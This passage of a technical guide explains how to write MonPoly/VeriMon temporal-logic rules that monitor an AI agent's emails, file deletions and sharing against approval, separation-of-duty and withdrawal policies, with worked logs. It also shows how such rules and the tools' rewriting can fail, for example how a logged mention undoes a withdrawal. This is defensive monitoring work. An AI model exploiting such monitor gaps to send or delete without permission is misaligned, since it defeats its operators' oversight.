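| send first, then mention | dan, at the time point of the send |

In the last case, the report stands even though the user mentions Dan later, because the rule requires the user to have mentioned him before the agent wrote to him.

An author who wants only strictly earlier mentions to count can use `PREV`, which refers to the time point before the present one:

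```
send(a) AND NOT PREV ONCE mentioned(a)
```

At time point 3, the table for `PREV ONCE mentioned(a)` contains only ana, so the monitor reports dan. Whether this is better depends on how the logger groups events. If it puts a user's message and the agent's response at one time point, the strict formula raises a false alarm, because the message came first. If the trusted addresses come from tool results instead, and the logger puts each call and its result at one time point, the strict formula is correct, because the agent made the call before it had the result.

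A time interval that excludes zero, as in `ONCE[1,*) mentioned(a)`, is a poor substitute for `PREV`. The interval measures clock time, so it excludes earlier time points with the same timestamp as the send. An agent that answers within the same second as the user's message would break the rule. If all timestamps in a log are equal, every email would be a violation.

If the chat server and the email tool write separate logs with timestamps in whole seconds, the order of two events within the same second can also be unknown. Basin and colleagues describe a class of formulas that a monitor can check correctly on such logs, because the verdict is the same for every possible order of the events. The address rule isn't in this class, as the example of Dan shows, so the system has to record the order itself, for instance by passing both kinds of event through a single logger.

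### Which formulas MonPoly accepts

MonPoly's restrictions adapt relational algebra normal form to formulas with temporal operators. The table follows the summary in the retrospective. The letters α and β stand for formulas that MonPoly already accepts.

| Formula | Condition | Table operation |
|---|---|---|
| an event, such as `send(a)` | each argument is a variable or a constant | select rows and columns |
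| `α AND β` | none | join |
| `α AND NOT β` | every free variable of β is free in α | anti-join |
| `α AND` a comparison, such as `x <= y` | every variable in the comparison is free in α | select rows |
| `α AND x = t` | every variable of the term t is free in α, and x is not | compute a new column |
| `α OR β` | α and β have the same free variables | union |
| `NOT α` on its own | α has no free variables | swap true and false |
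| `EXISTS x. α` | none | remove a column |
| `PREV α`, `NEXT α` | none | shift the table by one time point |
| `α SINCE β`, `(NOT α) SINCE β` | every free variable of α is free in β | update a stored table |
| `α UNTIL β`, `(NOT α) UNTIL β` | as for `SINCE`, and the interval has an upper limit | update stored tables |

In `ONCE β` and `EVENTUALLY β`, the left side is always true and has no variables. So `ONCE` can precede any accepted formula, and `EVENTUALLY` can too if it has a time limit.

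A negation with free variables may appear only after `AND` or on the left of `SINCE` or `UNTIL`. In each case, a positive formula supplies the rows. A negation on the left of `SINCE` suits permissions that a user can withdraw. The right side of `SINCE` adds rows to the stored table, and the negation deletes them.

The condition on `OR` allows a natural extension of the address rule. If the agent may also write to people in the user's contacts, the formula is:

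```
send(a) AND NOT (ONCE mentioned(a) OR ONCE contact(a))
```

Both alternatives have the single free variable a. If contacts also have a name, the right alternative becomes `ONCE EXISTS n. contact(n, a)`. A disjunction whose alternatives have different free variables has to be rewritten or replaced, even if a guard outside it restricts them all.

"Always in the past" is another source of trouble. MonPoly writes it as `PAST ALWAYS` and replaces `PAST ALWAYS α` by `NOT ONCE NOT α`. Suppose a directory service logs the trusted addresses at every time point, and the agent may write only to an address that has been trusted throughout the session. The positive half of the rule, `send(a) AND PAST ALWAYS trusted(a)`, finds the permitted emails, but it becomes:

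```
send(a) AND NOT ONCE NOT trusted(a)
```

The inner `NOT trusted(a)` has a free variable and no guard, so its table is infinite. An equivalent formula starts from the first time point, which is the only one where `PREV TRUE` is false:

```
send(a) AND (trusted(a) SINCE (trusted(a) AND NOT PREV TRUE))
```

The stored table now begins with the addresses that were trusted at the first time point and loses each one that stops being trusted. VeriMon, a relative of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof of correctness, accepted only a fragment of formulas, which Huerta y Munive thought was too restrictive because it excluded such common operators. He defined a larger fragment, proved it sound in the proof assistant used for VeriMon and added it to VeriMon's first implementation.

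Comparisons need a guard for the same reason as negations, since infinitely many numbers are at most 10,000. The guide's rule on bank withdrawals, which limits each customer to $10,000 in 30 days, has such a comparison. A limit of $500 in 24 hours on an agent's payments to any one payee can have the same form:

```
(total <- SUM x; p ONCE[0,1d] pay(p,x) AND tp(i)) AND total > 500
```

The part in brackets sums the amounts x for each payee p. The table of totals is finite, and the comparison keeps the rows above the limit. `tp(i)` gives the number of the time point. Basin and colleagues run the withdrawal formula on a log in which Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30. `tp(i)` keeps the two withdrawals as separate rows, so MonPoly reports Alice with $12,000. Otherwise they would be the same row, and the sum would be $6,000. Charlie's withdrawals of $2,000 and $9,000 are 40 days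 apart, so they never count towards the same sum.

Only future operators need an upper time limit, because without one the monitor of a running session might wait forever for an event. For a finished log, Basin and colleagues suggest replacing a missing limit with one larger than the last timestamp. They warn that the new formula isn't always equivalent to the original and that MonPoly may delay its output until it has read the last entry. The address rule refers only to the past, so the monitor can decide whether each email is allowed as soon as it reads it.

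Schneider and Traytel formally define the test as a short recursive function, which makes it easy to apply by hand to the three formulations. The negation alone fails because it matches none of the function's cases. The implication, rewritten as a disjunction, has the same free variable on both sides, but it fails when the function checks `NOT send(a)`. The violation formula passes because `send(a)` and `ONCE mentioned(a)` both pass and the second has no variables beyond those in the first.

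Their fragment is simpler than MonPoly's. It has no sums and no comparisons other than equality, and `NEXT` needs an upper time limit. It doesn't accept `NOT EXISTS a. send(a)` on its own, but it does accept the equivalent `TRUE AND NOT EXISTS a. send(a)`.

Every formula that passes has finite tables, but some harmless formulas fail. Basin and colleagues give the example `p(x) AND (q(x, y) SINCE r(y))`. This formula is domain-independent because the events `p` and `r` together limit the possible pairs, but it is outside the fragment because x appears on the left side of `SINCE` and not on the right.

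### Checking, negating and rewriting

An author can check a formula with MonPoly's `-check` option instead of applying the table by hand. MonPoly then prints the formula as parsed, the rewritten formula and the free variables, without monitoring anything. If the formula is not monitorable, it also prints the offending part and the reason. For the implication, the rewritten formula is `(NOT send(a)) OR ONCE mentioned(a)`, and the offending part is `NOT send(a)`. The reason is the rule above that a negated formula must have no free variables unless it stands after `AND` or on the left of `SINCE` or `UNTIL`.

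MonPoly's message shows where the infinite table arises, but the correction doesn't always belong there. Adding a guard to `NOT send(a)` wouldn't fix this formula, because it describes compliance and the monitor needs the violations. The option `-negate` negates the whole formula. MonPoly then analyses `NOT (send(a) IMPLIES ONCE mentioned(a))`, pushes the negation inward and obtains the violation formula, which it accepts.

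The README of an early MonPoly release uses this option for a rule of the same kind, that someone must have approved a report in the seven days before its publication:

```
publish(?r) IMPLIES ONCE[0,7d] approve(?r)
```

The question marks are part of the older notation for variables. In the example log, report 163 is approved and report 160 is published at the same time point. With `-negate`, MonPoly outputs 160 at that time point and 152 at the next.

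MonPoly can accept a formula that doesn't express the intended rule. With `-negate`, `NOT ONCE mentioned(a)` on its own becomes `ONCE mentioned(a)`, which is monitorable. MonPoly would then report Ana as a violation at every time point of the log and never report Eve.

MonPoly rewrites formulas in two stages. It first replaces abbreviations by their definitions, removes double negations and, with `-negate`, pushes the negation inward. If the result isn't monitorable, it applies further rules that may make it so. Basin and colleagues call this procedure simple but incomplete. The option `-no_rw` switches the rewriting off. Combined with `-negate`, it makes MonPoly reject every formula with free variables, because the `NOT` stays at the front of the formula with no guard before it.

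The guide contains an instructive failure of the automatic rewriting. The rule is that a manager must approve every published report within six days. The first attempt, `publish(r) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,6] approve(m,r)`, leaves the manager m as a free variable. Its negation is true of each published report paired with every value that did not approve it, so MonPoly rejects it. The version that works is:

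```
publish(r) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,6] EXISTS m. approve(m,r)
```

Basin and colleagues present this as a rewriting that has to be done by hand, because MonPoly can't convert the negation of the following formula:

```
FORALL m. publish(r) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,6] approve(m,r)
```

But the two formulas have different meanings, so no correct rewriting could turn one into the other. The formula with `FORALL m` requires every value in the domain to approve the report, so on an infinite domain every publication violates it. The version that works reports only publications that nobody approved. The author should have put `EXISTS m` before `approve(m,r)` in the original rule.

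`-check` is worth running on formulas that MonPoly accepts, too, because it shows how MonPoly has grouped them. Temporal operators bind more weakly than `AND`, so `ONCE` applies to everything that follows it. Suppose the address rule is to cover only external recipients, and the logger marks those with an event `external(a)` when the agent sends the email:

```
send(a) AND NOT ONCE mentioned(a) AND external(a)
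```

MonPoly parses this as `send(a) AND NOT ONCE (mentioned(a) AND external(a))`. It accepts the formula because the variables satisfy every condition. But the user's mention and the `external` mark are at different time points, so the part in brackets is never true, and the monitor reports every email, including those to colleagues. Putting brackets around `ONCE mentioned(a)` fixes the formula.

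The printed formula can also show unnecessary work. The guide's example is `EXISTS x. (p(x,y) AND q(z))`, which pairs every row of `p` with every row of `q` before it removes x. `(EXISTS x. p(x,y)) AND q(z)` is equivalent but removes x first, which leaves fewer rows to pair.

### MonPoly since the 2017 guide

The first implementation of the algorithm for finite tables, which Basin and colleagues published in 2008, was a Java program. They used it to test whether MFOTL could express a range of security policies, then rewrote it in OCaml as the first version of MonPoly. Later versions added arithmetic, sums, and a faster method for `ONCE` and `EVENTUALLY` with time limits. In 2014, MonPoly came second in the offline track of the first international competition for runtime verification tools.

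The guide describes version 1.1.7 and gives SourceForge as the download site. ETH Zurich, where the project is based, has since moved the development repository to Bitbucket. There are also newer releases, such as version 1.4.2, which is used in copies of the Internet Computer's source code listed by Ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage*.

Named definitions are the most useful addition to MonPoly for people who write agent rules. The retrospective includes a policy for the Internet Computer that consists of ten definitions, most of them built on earlier ones, and a short final formula. An agent's operator could define `Allowed(a)` once, to hold for addresses that the user mentioned or that are in the contacts, and use it in the rules for emails, calendar invitations and shared files. MonPoly also gained data types for records, which suit tool calls with nested arguments.

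The 2023 retrospective allows a negated formula with free variables in the same three places as the error message in the 2017 guide, so each of the three formulations of the address rule gets the same verdict under both.

Several other monitors accept essentially the same fragment, so a rule written for MonPoly can generally be used with them too. CppMon and StaticMon are faster implementations in C++. HashMon replaces long strings with short random codes, which reduced memory use by a third in a test on Amazon reviews and could help when events contain whole emails.

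VeriMon is the slowest but has the strongest guarantee. Schneider, Basin and colleagues generated its core from a proof in the Isabelle proof assistant and replaced MonPoly's original algorithm with it. On a formula with past and future operators, VeriMon processed about 4,000 events per second, against 23,000 for the original. Both rates are far higher than a single agent session needs. The proof doesn't cover the code that reads the formula and the log, which VeriMon shares with MonPoly. Comparing the verified algorithm with existing monitors on random inputs revealed several errors in the unverified tools, including MonPoly. VeriMon may therefore be the better choice for a rule that guards payments, even though it is slower.

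## "Delete only what someone else approved"

In the address rule, the `send` event supplied the only variable, but the event that breaks an approval rule doesn't contain all the variables. If an agent deletes a file without approval, the log shows who asked for the deletion and which file it was, but no approver. The approver variable appears only under the negation, where nothing limits its values.

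### Where "there is an approver" belongs

The MonPoly guide's rule that a manager must approve every published report within six days has this structure. The previous section gave the version that works and noted that the guide's version with `FORALL` means something else. A small log, with timestamps in days, makes the difference visible:

```
@0 publish (7) (8)
@2 approve (kim, 7)
```

Kim approves report 7 in time, and nobody approves report 8. Three placements of the manager m give three tables at time point 0:

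| Violation formula | Table |
|---|---|
| `publish(r) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,6] approve(m,r)` | 7 with every value except kim; 8 with every value |
| `EXISTS m. (publish(r) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,6] approve(m,r))` | 7 and 8 |
| `publish(r) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,6] EXISTS m. approve(m,r)` | 8 |

The table in the top row is infinite because the manager, m, is a free variable. Basin and colleagues explain that a missing approval is not any particular manager's fault, so every value of m belongs in the table.

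The middle row is the negation of the guide's `FORALL m. publish(r) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,6] approve(m,r)`, because "not for all m" means "there is an m for which not". Its table contains report 7 because Lee, another manager, didn't approve it. The bottom row's table doesn't, which confirms that the guide's two versions differ.

Grouping the formula differently doesn't fix it. In MonPoly's grammar, `FORALL` binds more weakly than `IMPLIES`, so without brackets it covers the whole implication. Putting brackets around `FORALL m. publish(r)` leaves the m in `approve(m,r)` outside the quantifier, so it is free again, as in the top row.

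The mistake is easy to make because a quantifier in front of an implication has a different effect on each side of it. If φ doesn't contain m, these equivalences hold:

| With the quantifier in front | With the quantifier moved inside |
|---|---|
| `FORALL m. (approve(m,r) IMPLIES φ)` | `(EXISTS m. approve(m,r)) IMPLIES φ` |
| `FORALL m. (φ IMPLIES approve(m,r))` | `φ IMPLIES FORALL m. approve(m,r)` |

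"If any manager approves the report, the agent must archive it" has the upper form, so `FORALL m` in front is correct. In the guide's rule, the manager appears in the conclusion instead of the condition, so the same quantifier means that everyone must approve.

An author can avoid the problem by putting only the variables needed to investigate a violation in the "for all" at the front of the rule. These variables become the columns of the table. Any other variable needs an `EXISTS` close to the event that contains it. For example, investigating a missing approval requires the report number but not the manager.

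The `EXISTS` can stand on either side of `ONCE` or `EVENTUALLY`, since "at some time someone approved" means the same as "someone approved at some time". Putting it inside usually takes less storage, because `ONCE EXISTS m. approve(m,f)` needs one row per file, while `EXISTS m. ONCE approve(m,f)` needs one row for each pair of approver and file. In their 2008 paper, Basin and colleagues list moving `EXISTS` inside `NEXT` among their optimizations.

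For an agent that may delete only approved files, this gives:

```
delete(u,f) AND NOT ONCE EXISTS m. approve(m,f)
```

Here `delete(u,f)` records that the agent deleted file f at the request of user u, and `approve(m,f)` records that m approved the deletion. Ana can satisfy this rule by approving her own request.

### An approver other than the requester

*Separation of duty* is the security principle that one person should not be able to complete a sensitive action alone. For the deletion rule, it means that the approver m must differ from the requester u:

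```
delete(u,f) AND NOT ONCE EXISTS m. (approve(m,f) AND NOT m = u)
```

The following log has one permitted deletion and two violations:

```
@0  approve (ben, plan)
@10 approve (ana, budget)
@20 delete (ana, plan)
@30 delete (ana, budget)
@40 delete (ana, notes)
```

Ben approved deleting the plan, so Ana may have it deleted. Only Ana approved deleting the budget, and nobody approved deleting the notes, so she may not have either of those deleted.

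The formula is domain-independent. The values of u and f come from the present deletion and those of m from past approvals, so no other value affects the answer. It also passes the safe-range test if `ONCE` restricts the same variables as the formula after it. MonPoly still rejects it, because u appears in the bracketed part only in the comparison. At time point 0, that part is true for Ben, the plan and every u except Ben, so `ONCE` would have to store the plan paired with infinitely many possible requesters.

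The `NOT` causes the difficulty. MonPoly accepts `approve(m,f) AND m = u`, since it can fill the column u by copying m. An easier rule to write is `delete(u,f) AND ONCE approve(u,f)`, under which nobody may request the deletion of a file they approved themselves. But this is a different rule, because it allows the deletion of the notes, which nobody approved, and forbids Ana to delete a file that both she and Ben approved.

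The original rule needs a repair in two steps. The comparison `m = u` has the same truth value at every time point, because m and u keep their values while `ONCE` looks back through the trace. `ONCE` therefore doesn't have to cover it. Moving `EXISTS m` out of `ONCE`, and then the comparison, gives:

```
delete(u,f) AND NOT EXISTS m. ((ONCE approve(m,f)) AND NOT m = u)
```

`ONCE` now stores only approvals, which are finite in number, but u still has no guard inside the `EXISTS`. The equivalence that *Adding Negation* uses for negated quantifiers supplies one: `P AND NOT Q` is the same as `P AND NOT (P AND Q)`. If P is false, both sides are false, and if P is true, `P AND Q` is true exactly when Q is. Take `delete(u,f)` as P and everything after the `NOT` as Q. The copy of P can move inside `EXISTS m` because it doesn't contain m:

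```
delete(u,f) AND NOT EXISTS m.
  ((delete(u,f) AND ONCE approve(m,f)) AND NOT m = u)
```

Every part now has a finite table. By time point 2, the stored table for `ONCE approve(m,f)` contains (ben, plan) and (ana, budget), and the monitor proceeds as follows:

| Time point | `delete(u,f)` | Joined with approvals: (u, f, m) | Rows in which m differs from u | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (ana, plan) | (ana, plan, ben) | (ana, plan, ben) | none |
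| 3 | (ana, budget) | (ana, budget, ana) | none | (ana, budget) |
| 4 | (ana, notes) | none | none | (ana, notes) |

The brackets and the order matter. Without the brackets around the join, `ONCE` also covers the comparison, and u again has no guard. Writing the formula as `delete(u,f) AND ((ONCE approve(m,f)) AND NOT m = u)` doesn't change its meaning, but a monitor that works from the inside out would have to evaluate the right-hand bracket first, which contains no guard for u. *Adding Negation* avoids this by placing each inequality after the parts that restrict both of its variables.

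VeriMon's definition of monitorable formulas in *Theory Monitor*, a file of its Isabelle proof, is stricter. It doesn't accept an equality between two different variables by itself, and any negated part of an `AND` must be acceptable by itself. `NOT m = u` therefore fails even with guards for both variables. The logger can get around this by writing an event `same(u,u)` with each deletion, so that `NOT same(m,u)` can replace `NOT m = u`. At time point 3, the table for `same` contains (ana, ana), and the anti-join removes the row in which Ana is both requester and approver.

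Inconsistent spelling is more dangerous here than in the address rule, where it caused only false alarms. If the approval log calls Ana `ana@corp` and the deletion log calls her `ana`, the monitor treats these as two people and accepts Ana's approval of her own request. The logger should record each person's fixed account identifier in both events.

### Conditions that change after the approval

Suppose that approvals by the requester's own subordinates don't count, because a subordinate may not feel free to refuse. The log contains `reports(m,u)` at every time point at which m reports to u. The violation formula has the same shape as before:

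```
delete(u,f) AND NOT ONCE EXISTS m. (approve(m,f) AND NOT reports(m,u))
```

Again, u occurs only under the inner negation. But `reports(m,u)` can change over time, so moving it out of `ONCE` changes the rule. The condition `(ONCE approve(m,f)) AND NOT reports(m,u)` tests who reports to whom when the agent deletes the file. If Ben approved the deletion while he worked for Ana but moved to another team before the deletion, his approval would count under the new formula but not under the original one.

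Copying `delete(u,f)` directly under `ONCE` is no better:

```
ONCE EXISTS m. ((delete(u,f) AND approve(m,f)) AND NOT reports(m,u))
```

This requires the deletion to happen at the same time point as the approval. Deletions normally happen later, so the table would be empty and the monitor would report every deletion as a violation. The equivalence of `P AND NOT Q` and `P AND NOT (P AND Q)` allows a copy of P only where the formula still refers to the present time point, and inside `ONCE` it refers to an earlier one.

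At the time of the approval, the true statement is that the deletion *will* happen. The guard can therefore go under `ONCE` with an `EVENTUALLY` in front of it, as in the example `p(x) AND ONCE[I] NOT q(x)` at the start. If approvals are valid for seven days, the formula becomes:

```
delete(u,f) AND NOT ONCE[0,7d] EXISTS m.
  ((approve(m,f) AND EVENTUALLY[0,7d] delete(u,f)) AND NOT reports(m,u))
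```

As before, this works only if `ONCE` has an upper time limit. Even then, the copy can delay the verdict, because the algorithm of Basin and colleagues can't evaluate a past operator until it has evaluated any future operator inside it. The monitor may therefore not report a forbidden deletion until a week later, which is too late to block it, even though nothing that happens during that week can change the verdict.

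### Errors in copied guards

It is easy to make mistakes when copying guards under temporal operators. Tirore (2020), in *Verified Rewriting of MFOTL Formulas*, used the Isabelle proof assistant to check a list of such equivalences from Samuel Müller's doctoral thesis, on which MonPoly's automatic rewriting was based. Eight of them were wrong, and MonPoly used some of the eight at the time. All had the same fault, an incorrect lower time limit on the copied guard. Tirore's counterexample is this formula:

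```
s(y) AND (((NOT p(y)) AND q(x)) SINCE[10,12] r(x,y))
```

He evaluates it on a log of four time points, the last of which has no events:

```
@0  r (1,2)
@8  q (1)
@10 s (2) q (1)
@20
```

At timestamp 10, the formula is true for x = 1 and y = 2, because `r(1,2)` occurred ten units earlier, `q(1)` has held at every time point since then and `p(2)` has never occurred. The faulty rule copies the guard `s(y)` into the left side of `SINCE` as `EVENTUALLY[10,12] s(y)`. The left side must hold at timestamp 8, where the copied guard requires `s(2)` between timestamps 18 and 20. But `s(2)` occurs at timestamp 10, so the rewritten formula is false.

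The limits 10 and 12 apply to the distance between the present and `r(1,2)`. The left side of `SINCE` has to hold at every time point after `r(1,2)` up to the present, and these can be anywhere from 0 to 12 away. The correct copy is therefore `EVENTUALLY[0,12] s(y)`. Under a `NOT`, as in most violation formulas, the faulty version would cause false alarms, because the part after the `NOT` would be true too rarely. Outside a `NOT`, it would hide violations.

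Tirore also found that copying a guard into an `EXISTS` is wrong if the guard contains the variable that the `EXISTS` binds. Suppose an author uses m for both the requester and the approver:

```
delete(m,f) AND NOT EXISTS m. ONCE approve(m,f)
```

This is a legal formula, and the two variables called m are unrelated. If the author copies the guard without renaming one of them, the inner part becomes `EXISTS m. (delete(m,f) AND ONCE approve(m,f))`, meaning that the requester approved the deletion. Ana's deletion of the plan, which Ben approved, would then count as a violation. Conversion to safe-range normal form avoids this by renaming variables first. MonPoly's rewriting function had a related error with captured variables, according to Tirore.

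Supplying a formula that is already monitorable avoids MonPoly's guard-copying rules. If MonPoly has rewritten a formula, its author should compare the time limits in the `-check` output with those of the original.

### Repairs that use only the past

The rule about subordinates has two other repairs, and neither needs a future operator.

One is to log the requester earlier. In many organizations, a user files a request before anyone approves it. If the log records this as `request(u,f)`, the monitor already knows u at the time of the approval:

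```
delete(u,f) AND NOT ONCE EXISTS m.
  ((approve(m,f) AND ONCE request(u,f)) AND NOT reports(m,u))
```

The guard for u now comes from events before the approval, so the monitor can reach a verdict at once. The rule is now slightly stricter, because an approval given before the request no longer counts. That may be an improvement, since an approver who doesn't know who is asking can't judge the request properly.

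The other repair works on the log as it is. It uses `tp(k)`, the number of the current time point, to give each approval a permanent label:

```
delete(u,f) AND NOT EXISTS m, k.
  ((delete(u,f) AND ONCE (approve(m,f) AND tp(k)))
   AND NOT ONCE ((approve(m,f) AND reports(m,u)) AND tp(k)))
```

Whether Ben reported to Ana at time point 0 stays fixed even if he later reports to someone else. So a condition that contains k can stay outside the `ONCE` that finds the approval, as `m = u` could. The upper `ONCE` stores the approvals with their time points. The lower one stores, for each approval, the people the approver reported to at the time of that approval.

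Suppose Ben approves the deletion of the plan at time point 0, while he reports to Ana. The upper table contains (ben, plan, 0) and the lower one (ben, plan, ana, 0). If Ana later has the plan deleted, the join produces a row with Ana, the plan, Ben and 0. The anti-join removes it, so no valid approval is left and the monitor reports a violation. If Cleo has the plan deleted instead, the lower table has no row for her, so Ben's approval counts.

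This formula needs more memory, because two approvals of the same file by the same person now take two rows. If the monitor lacks `tp`, the logger can give each approval its own identifier, and k then stands for that identifier. If neither the log nor the formula can change in this way, the author needs a monitor that accepts negation without guards.

### Exemptions with different columns

A rule can also fail because its exceptions concern different variables. Suppose an agent may share a document with someone if an administrator has approved the recipient, or has approved the document for anyone. With `share(d,a)` for sharing document d with address a, the violation formula would be:

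```
share(d,a) AND NOT ((ONCE recipient_ok(a)) OR ONCE document_ok(d))
```

The two sides of the `OR` have different columns, a on the left and d on the right, so MonPoly can't form their union.

The remedy is to push the `NOT` inward. "Neither the recipient nor the document is approved" is a conjunction of two negations:

```
(share(d,a) AND NOT (ONCE recipient_ok(a))) AND NOT (ONCE document_ok(d))
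```

Each negation is now an anti-join, and the table on its left always has both columns. Suppose the administrator has approved the recipient Ben and the document "handbook". The agent then shares the plan with Ben, the handbook with Eve and the plan with Eve, all at one time point:

| Step | Rows that remain |
|---|---|
| `share(d,a)` | (plan, ben), (handbook, eve), (plan, eve) |
| remove approved recipients | (handbook, eve), (plan, eve) |
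| remove approved documents | (plan, eve) |

The order of the two anti-joins doesn't affect the result, and the author doesn't have to copy a guard. Each further exemption adds one more anti-join, as long as it has no variables beyond d and a. The same method works if the log records permissions for pairs and uses a special value for everyone, as in `permit(d,a)` and `permit(d,"anyone")`. The second has only the column d, so it can't share an `OR` with the first, but it can have its own anti-join. If the author writes the rule as an implication and runs MonPoly with `-negate`, the tool pushes the negation inward.

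It is harder to list the permitted shares, for example for an audit, because that formula has no `NOT` to push inward:

```
share(d,a) AND ((ONCE recipient_ok(a)) OR ONCE document_ok(d))
```

Here the guard has to go into both alternatives:

```
(share(d,a) AND ONCE recipient_ok(a)) OR (share(d,a) AND ONCE document_ok(d))
```

Rule authors shouldn't rely on automatic rewriting for this. The rewriting in Müller's thesis copies a guard into an `OR` only if the left alternative fails to restrict one of its own variables. Tirore extended the check to the right alternative, but `recipient_ok(a)` and `document_ok(d)` each restrict their own variable, so neither version copies the guard. A correct check has to determine which variables the `OR` restricts as a whole. Tirore describes such a check but had no time to implement it.

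If the rule requires approval of both the recipient and the document, the obvious formula is monitorable but slow:

```
share(d,a) AND NOT ((ONCE recipient_ok(a)) AND ONCE document_ok(d))
```

The two tables under the `NOT` have no column in common, so joining 2,000 approved recipients with 5,000 approved documents gives ten million rows, even if the agent shares only one document. Splitting the negation avoids the join:

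```
(share(d,a) AND NOT ONCE recipient_ok(a)) OR
(share(d,a) AND NOT ONCE document_ok(d))
```

Both alternatives now have the columns d and a, so the `OR` is an ordinary union.

The deletion rule can have an exemption of this kind too. An agent that creates temporary files during its work should be able to remove them without asking anyone. With `created(f)` for the files that the agent created, the rule needs one more anti-join:

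```
(delete(u,f) AND NOT (ONCE created(f))) AND NOT EXISTS m.
  ((delete(u,f) AND ONCE approve(m,f)) AND NOT m = u)
```

The exemption never expires, so if the agent creates `draft.txt` and a user later saves their own file under that name, the agent may still delete it without approval.

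## "Send only while permission has not been withdrawn"

The exemption for files that the agent created uses `ONCE`, so it never ends. `SINCE` allows an exemption to end. If the log records `saved(f)` whenever a user saves file f, the condition `(NOT saved(f)) SINCE created(f)` exempts a temporary file only until a user saves something under its name. The address rule also needs `SINCE` if users can withdraw permission.

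### Permissions that can end

Suppose the log records `withdrawn(a)` when a user tells the agent to stop writing to a. The agent may write to an address if a user mentioned it and nobody has withdrawn it since. The violation formula is:

```
send(a) AND NOT ((NOT withdrawn(a)) SINCE mentioned(a))
```

In the following log, a user mentions Ana, withdraws her address and later mentions her again:

```
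@0  mentioned (ana) mentioned (ben)
@30 send (ana)
@60 withdrawn (ana)
@70 send (ana) send (ben)
@90 mentioned (ana)
@95 send (ana)
```

The monitor keeps one stored table for the `SINCE` formula:

| Time point | Change | Stored table | `send(a)` | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ana and ben enter | ana, ben | empty | none |
| 1 | none | ana, ben | ana | none |
| 2 | ana leaves | ben | empty | none |
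| 3 | none | ben | ana, ben | ana |
| 4 | ana enters | ana, ben | empty | none |
| 5 | none | ana, ben | ana | none |

A version with two `ONCE` operators is also monitorable, but it makes every withdrawal permanent:

```
send(a) AND NOT ((ONCE mentioned(a)) AND NOT ONCE withdrawn(a))
```

This formula also reports the email at time point 5, although the user had mentioned Ana again. It suits a rule that makes opt-outs final.

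The monitor allows the negation because it uses `withdrawn(a)` only to delete rows that a mention has added. Like MonPoly's test, VeriMon's test, which Schneider and Traytel call `safe_formula`, requires every variable on the left of `SINCE` to occur on the right as well.

VeriMon deletes the rows that match `withdrawn(a)` before it adds the present mentions, so an address that a user withdraws and mentions at the same time point ends up in the table. This agrees with the definition of `SINCE`, but it can defeat the rule. The message "Stop writing to ana@corp" contains Ana's address, so a program that extracts every address from the user's messages will log a mention along with the withdrawal. The withdrawal then has no effect. A guard on the right side fixes this:

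```
send(a) AND NOT ((NOT withdrawn(a)) SINCE (mentioned(a) AND NOT withdrawn(a)))
```

The question "Did you write to ana@corp after I told you to stop?" would still restore the permission, because it mentions Ana's address without withdrawing permission. Where withdrawals matter, the logger should record explicit grants, such as `allowed(a)`, instead of mentions.

The condition on variables matters when the log records who withdrew an address. `(NOT withdrawn(u,a)) SINCE mentioned(a)` fails, because u occurs only on the left. If anybody may withdraw an address, the left side should be `NOT EXISTS u. withdrawn(u,a)`. If a withdrawal should cancel only that user's own mentions, both events need the user:

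```
send(a) AND NOT EXISTS u. ((NOT withdrawn(u,a)) SINCE mentioned(u,a))
```

The stored table now has pairs, so if Kim and Lee both mentioned Ana and Kim withdraws Ana's address, the pair (lee, ana) remains and the agent may still write to Ana.

A user may also say "Stop sending emails" without naming anyone. Suppose the logger records this as `stop()`, an event without arguments. `NOT (withdrawn(a) OR stop())` is not monitorable as a left side, because the two parts of the `OR` have different columns. Two `SINCE` formulas do the job:

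```
send(a) AND NOT (((NOT withdrawn(a)) SINCE mentioned(a)) AND
                 ((NOT stop()) SINCE mentioned(a)))
```

The split doesn't change the meaning, because if different mentions of the same address make the two parts true, the later mention satisfies both. When a user stops all emails, the table for `stop()` contains one empty row. That row matches every stored row, so the anti-join empties the stored table.

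### On the allow-list throughout the past hour

Attackers who manage to put an address on an allow-list should not be able to use it at once. An operator could therefore require that an address has been on the list throughout the past hour. If a directory service logs `listed(a)` for every listed address at every time point, the violation formula is:

```
send(a) AND NOT PAST ALWAYS[0,1h] listed(a)
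```

After MonPoly has expanded `PAST ALWAYS` and the two outer negations have cancelled, this becomes:

```
send(a) AND ONCE[0,1h] NOT listed(a)
```

The inner negation has no guard, as in the rule about trusted addresses. Adding a copy of `send(a)` behind `EVENTUALLY[0,1h]` would guard it, but would delay each verdict by an hour.

A better rewriting uses the changes to the list instead of its contents. Suppose the log records `added(a)` and `removed(a)`:

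```
send(a) AND NOT ((NOT removed(a)) SINCE[1h,*) added(a))
```

The interval gives the age of the addition. An address is permitted if someone added it at least an hour ago and nobody has removed it since. The next log tests this on an address that an administrator removes and adds again:

```
@0    added (ana) added (ben)
@4000 send (ana)
@5000 removed (ana)
@5100 added (ana)
@6000 send (ana) send (ben)
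@8700 send (ana)
```

| Timestamp | Stored rows with the time they entered | At least 3,600 seconds old | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ana (0), ben (0) | none | none |
| 4000 | ana (0), ben (0) | ana, ben | none |
| 5000 | ben (0) | ben | none |
| 5100 | ben (0), ana (5100) | ben | none |
| 6000 | ben (0), ana (5100) | ben | ana |
| 8700 | ben (0), ana (5100) | ana, ben | none |

The removal deletes Ana's old row, so her hour starts again at 5100 and ends at 8700.

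Two similar formulas fail. With the interval `[0,1h]` in place of `[1h,*)`, the rule is reversed and permits only addresses that someone added within the last hour. Splitting the condition into two separate time limits also goes wrong:

```
send(a) AND NOT ((ONCE[1h,*) added(a)) AND NOT ONCE[0,1h] removed(a))
```

This gives the right verdicts on the log above. But if the administrator removes Ana at 5000 and never adds her again, an email to her at 9000 passes even though she has been off the list for 4,000 seconds. It passes because the addition is old enough and the removal is more than an hour old.

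The result also depends on how changes are logged. If the administration tool changes a contact's display name by removing and adding the entry, the agent can't email that contact for an hour. If the logger writes an `added` event for every existing entry when the session starts, the agent can't send any email for the first hour. The logger can avoid this by starting the log with these entries, dated when they were originally added.

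The two versions of the rule also differ when the log has gaps. Suppose an administrator adds Eve at 600, the agent writes to her at 3700, and the log contains no other time points. Eve has been on the list for 3,100 seconds, less than an hour. `PAST ALWAYS[0,1h] listed(a)` is still true of her, because it depends only on the time points in the log and she was listed at both. The version with `SINCE` reports the email, as the operator wanted.

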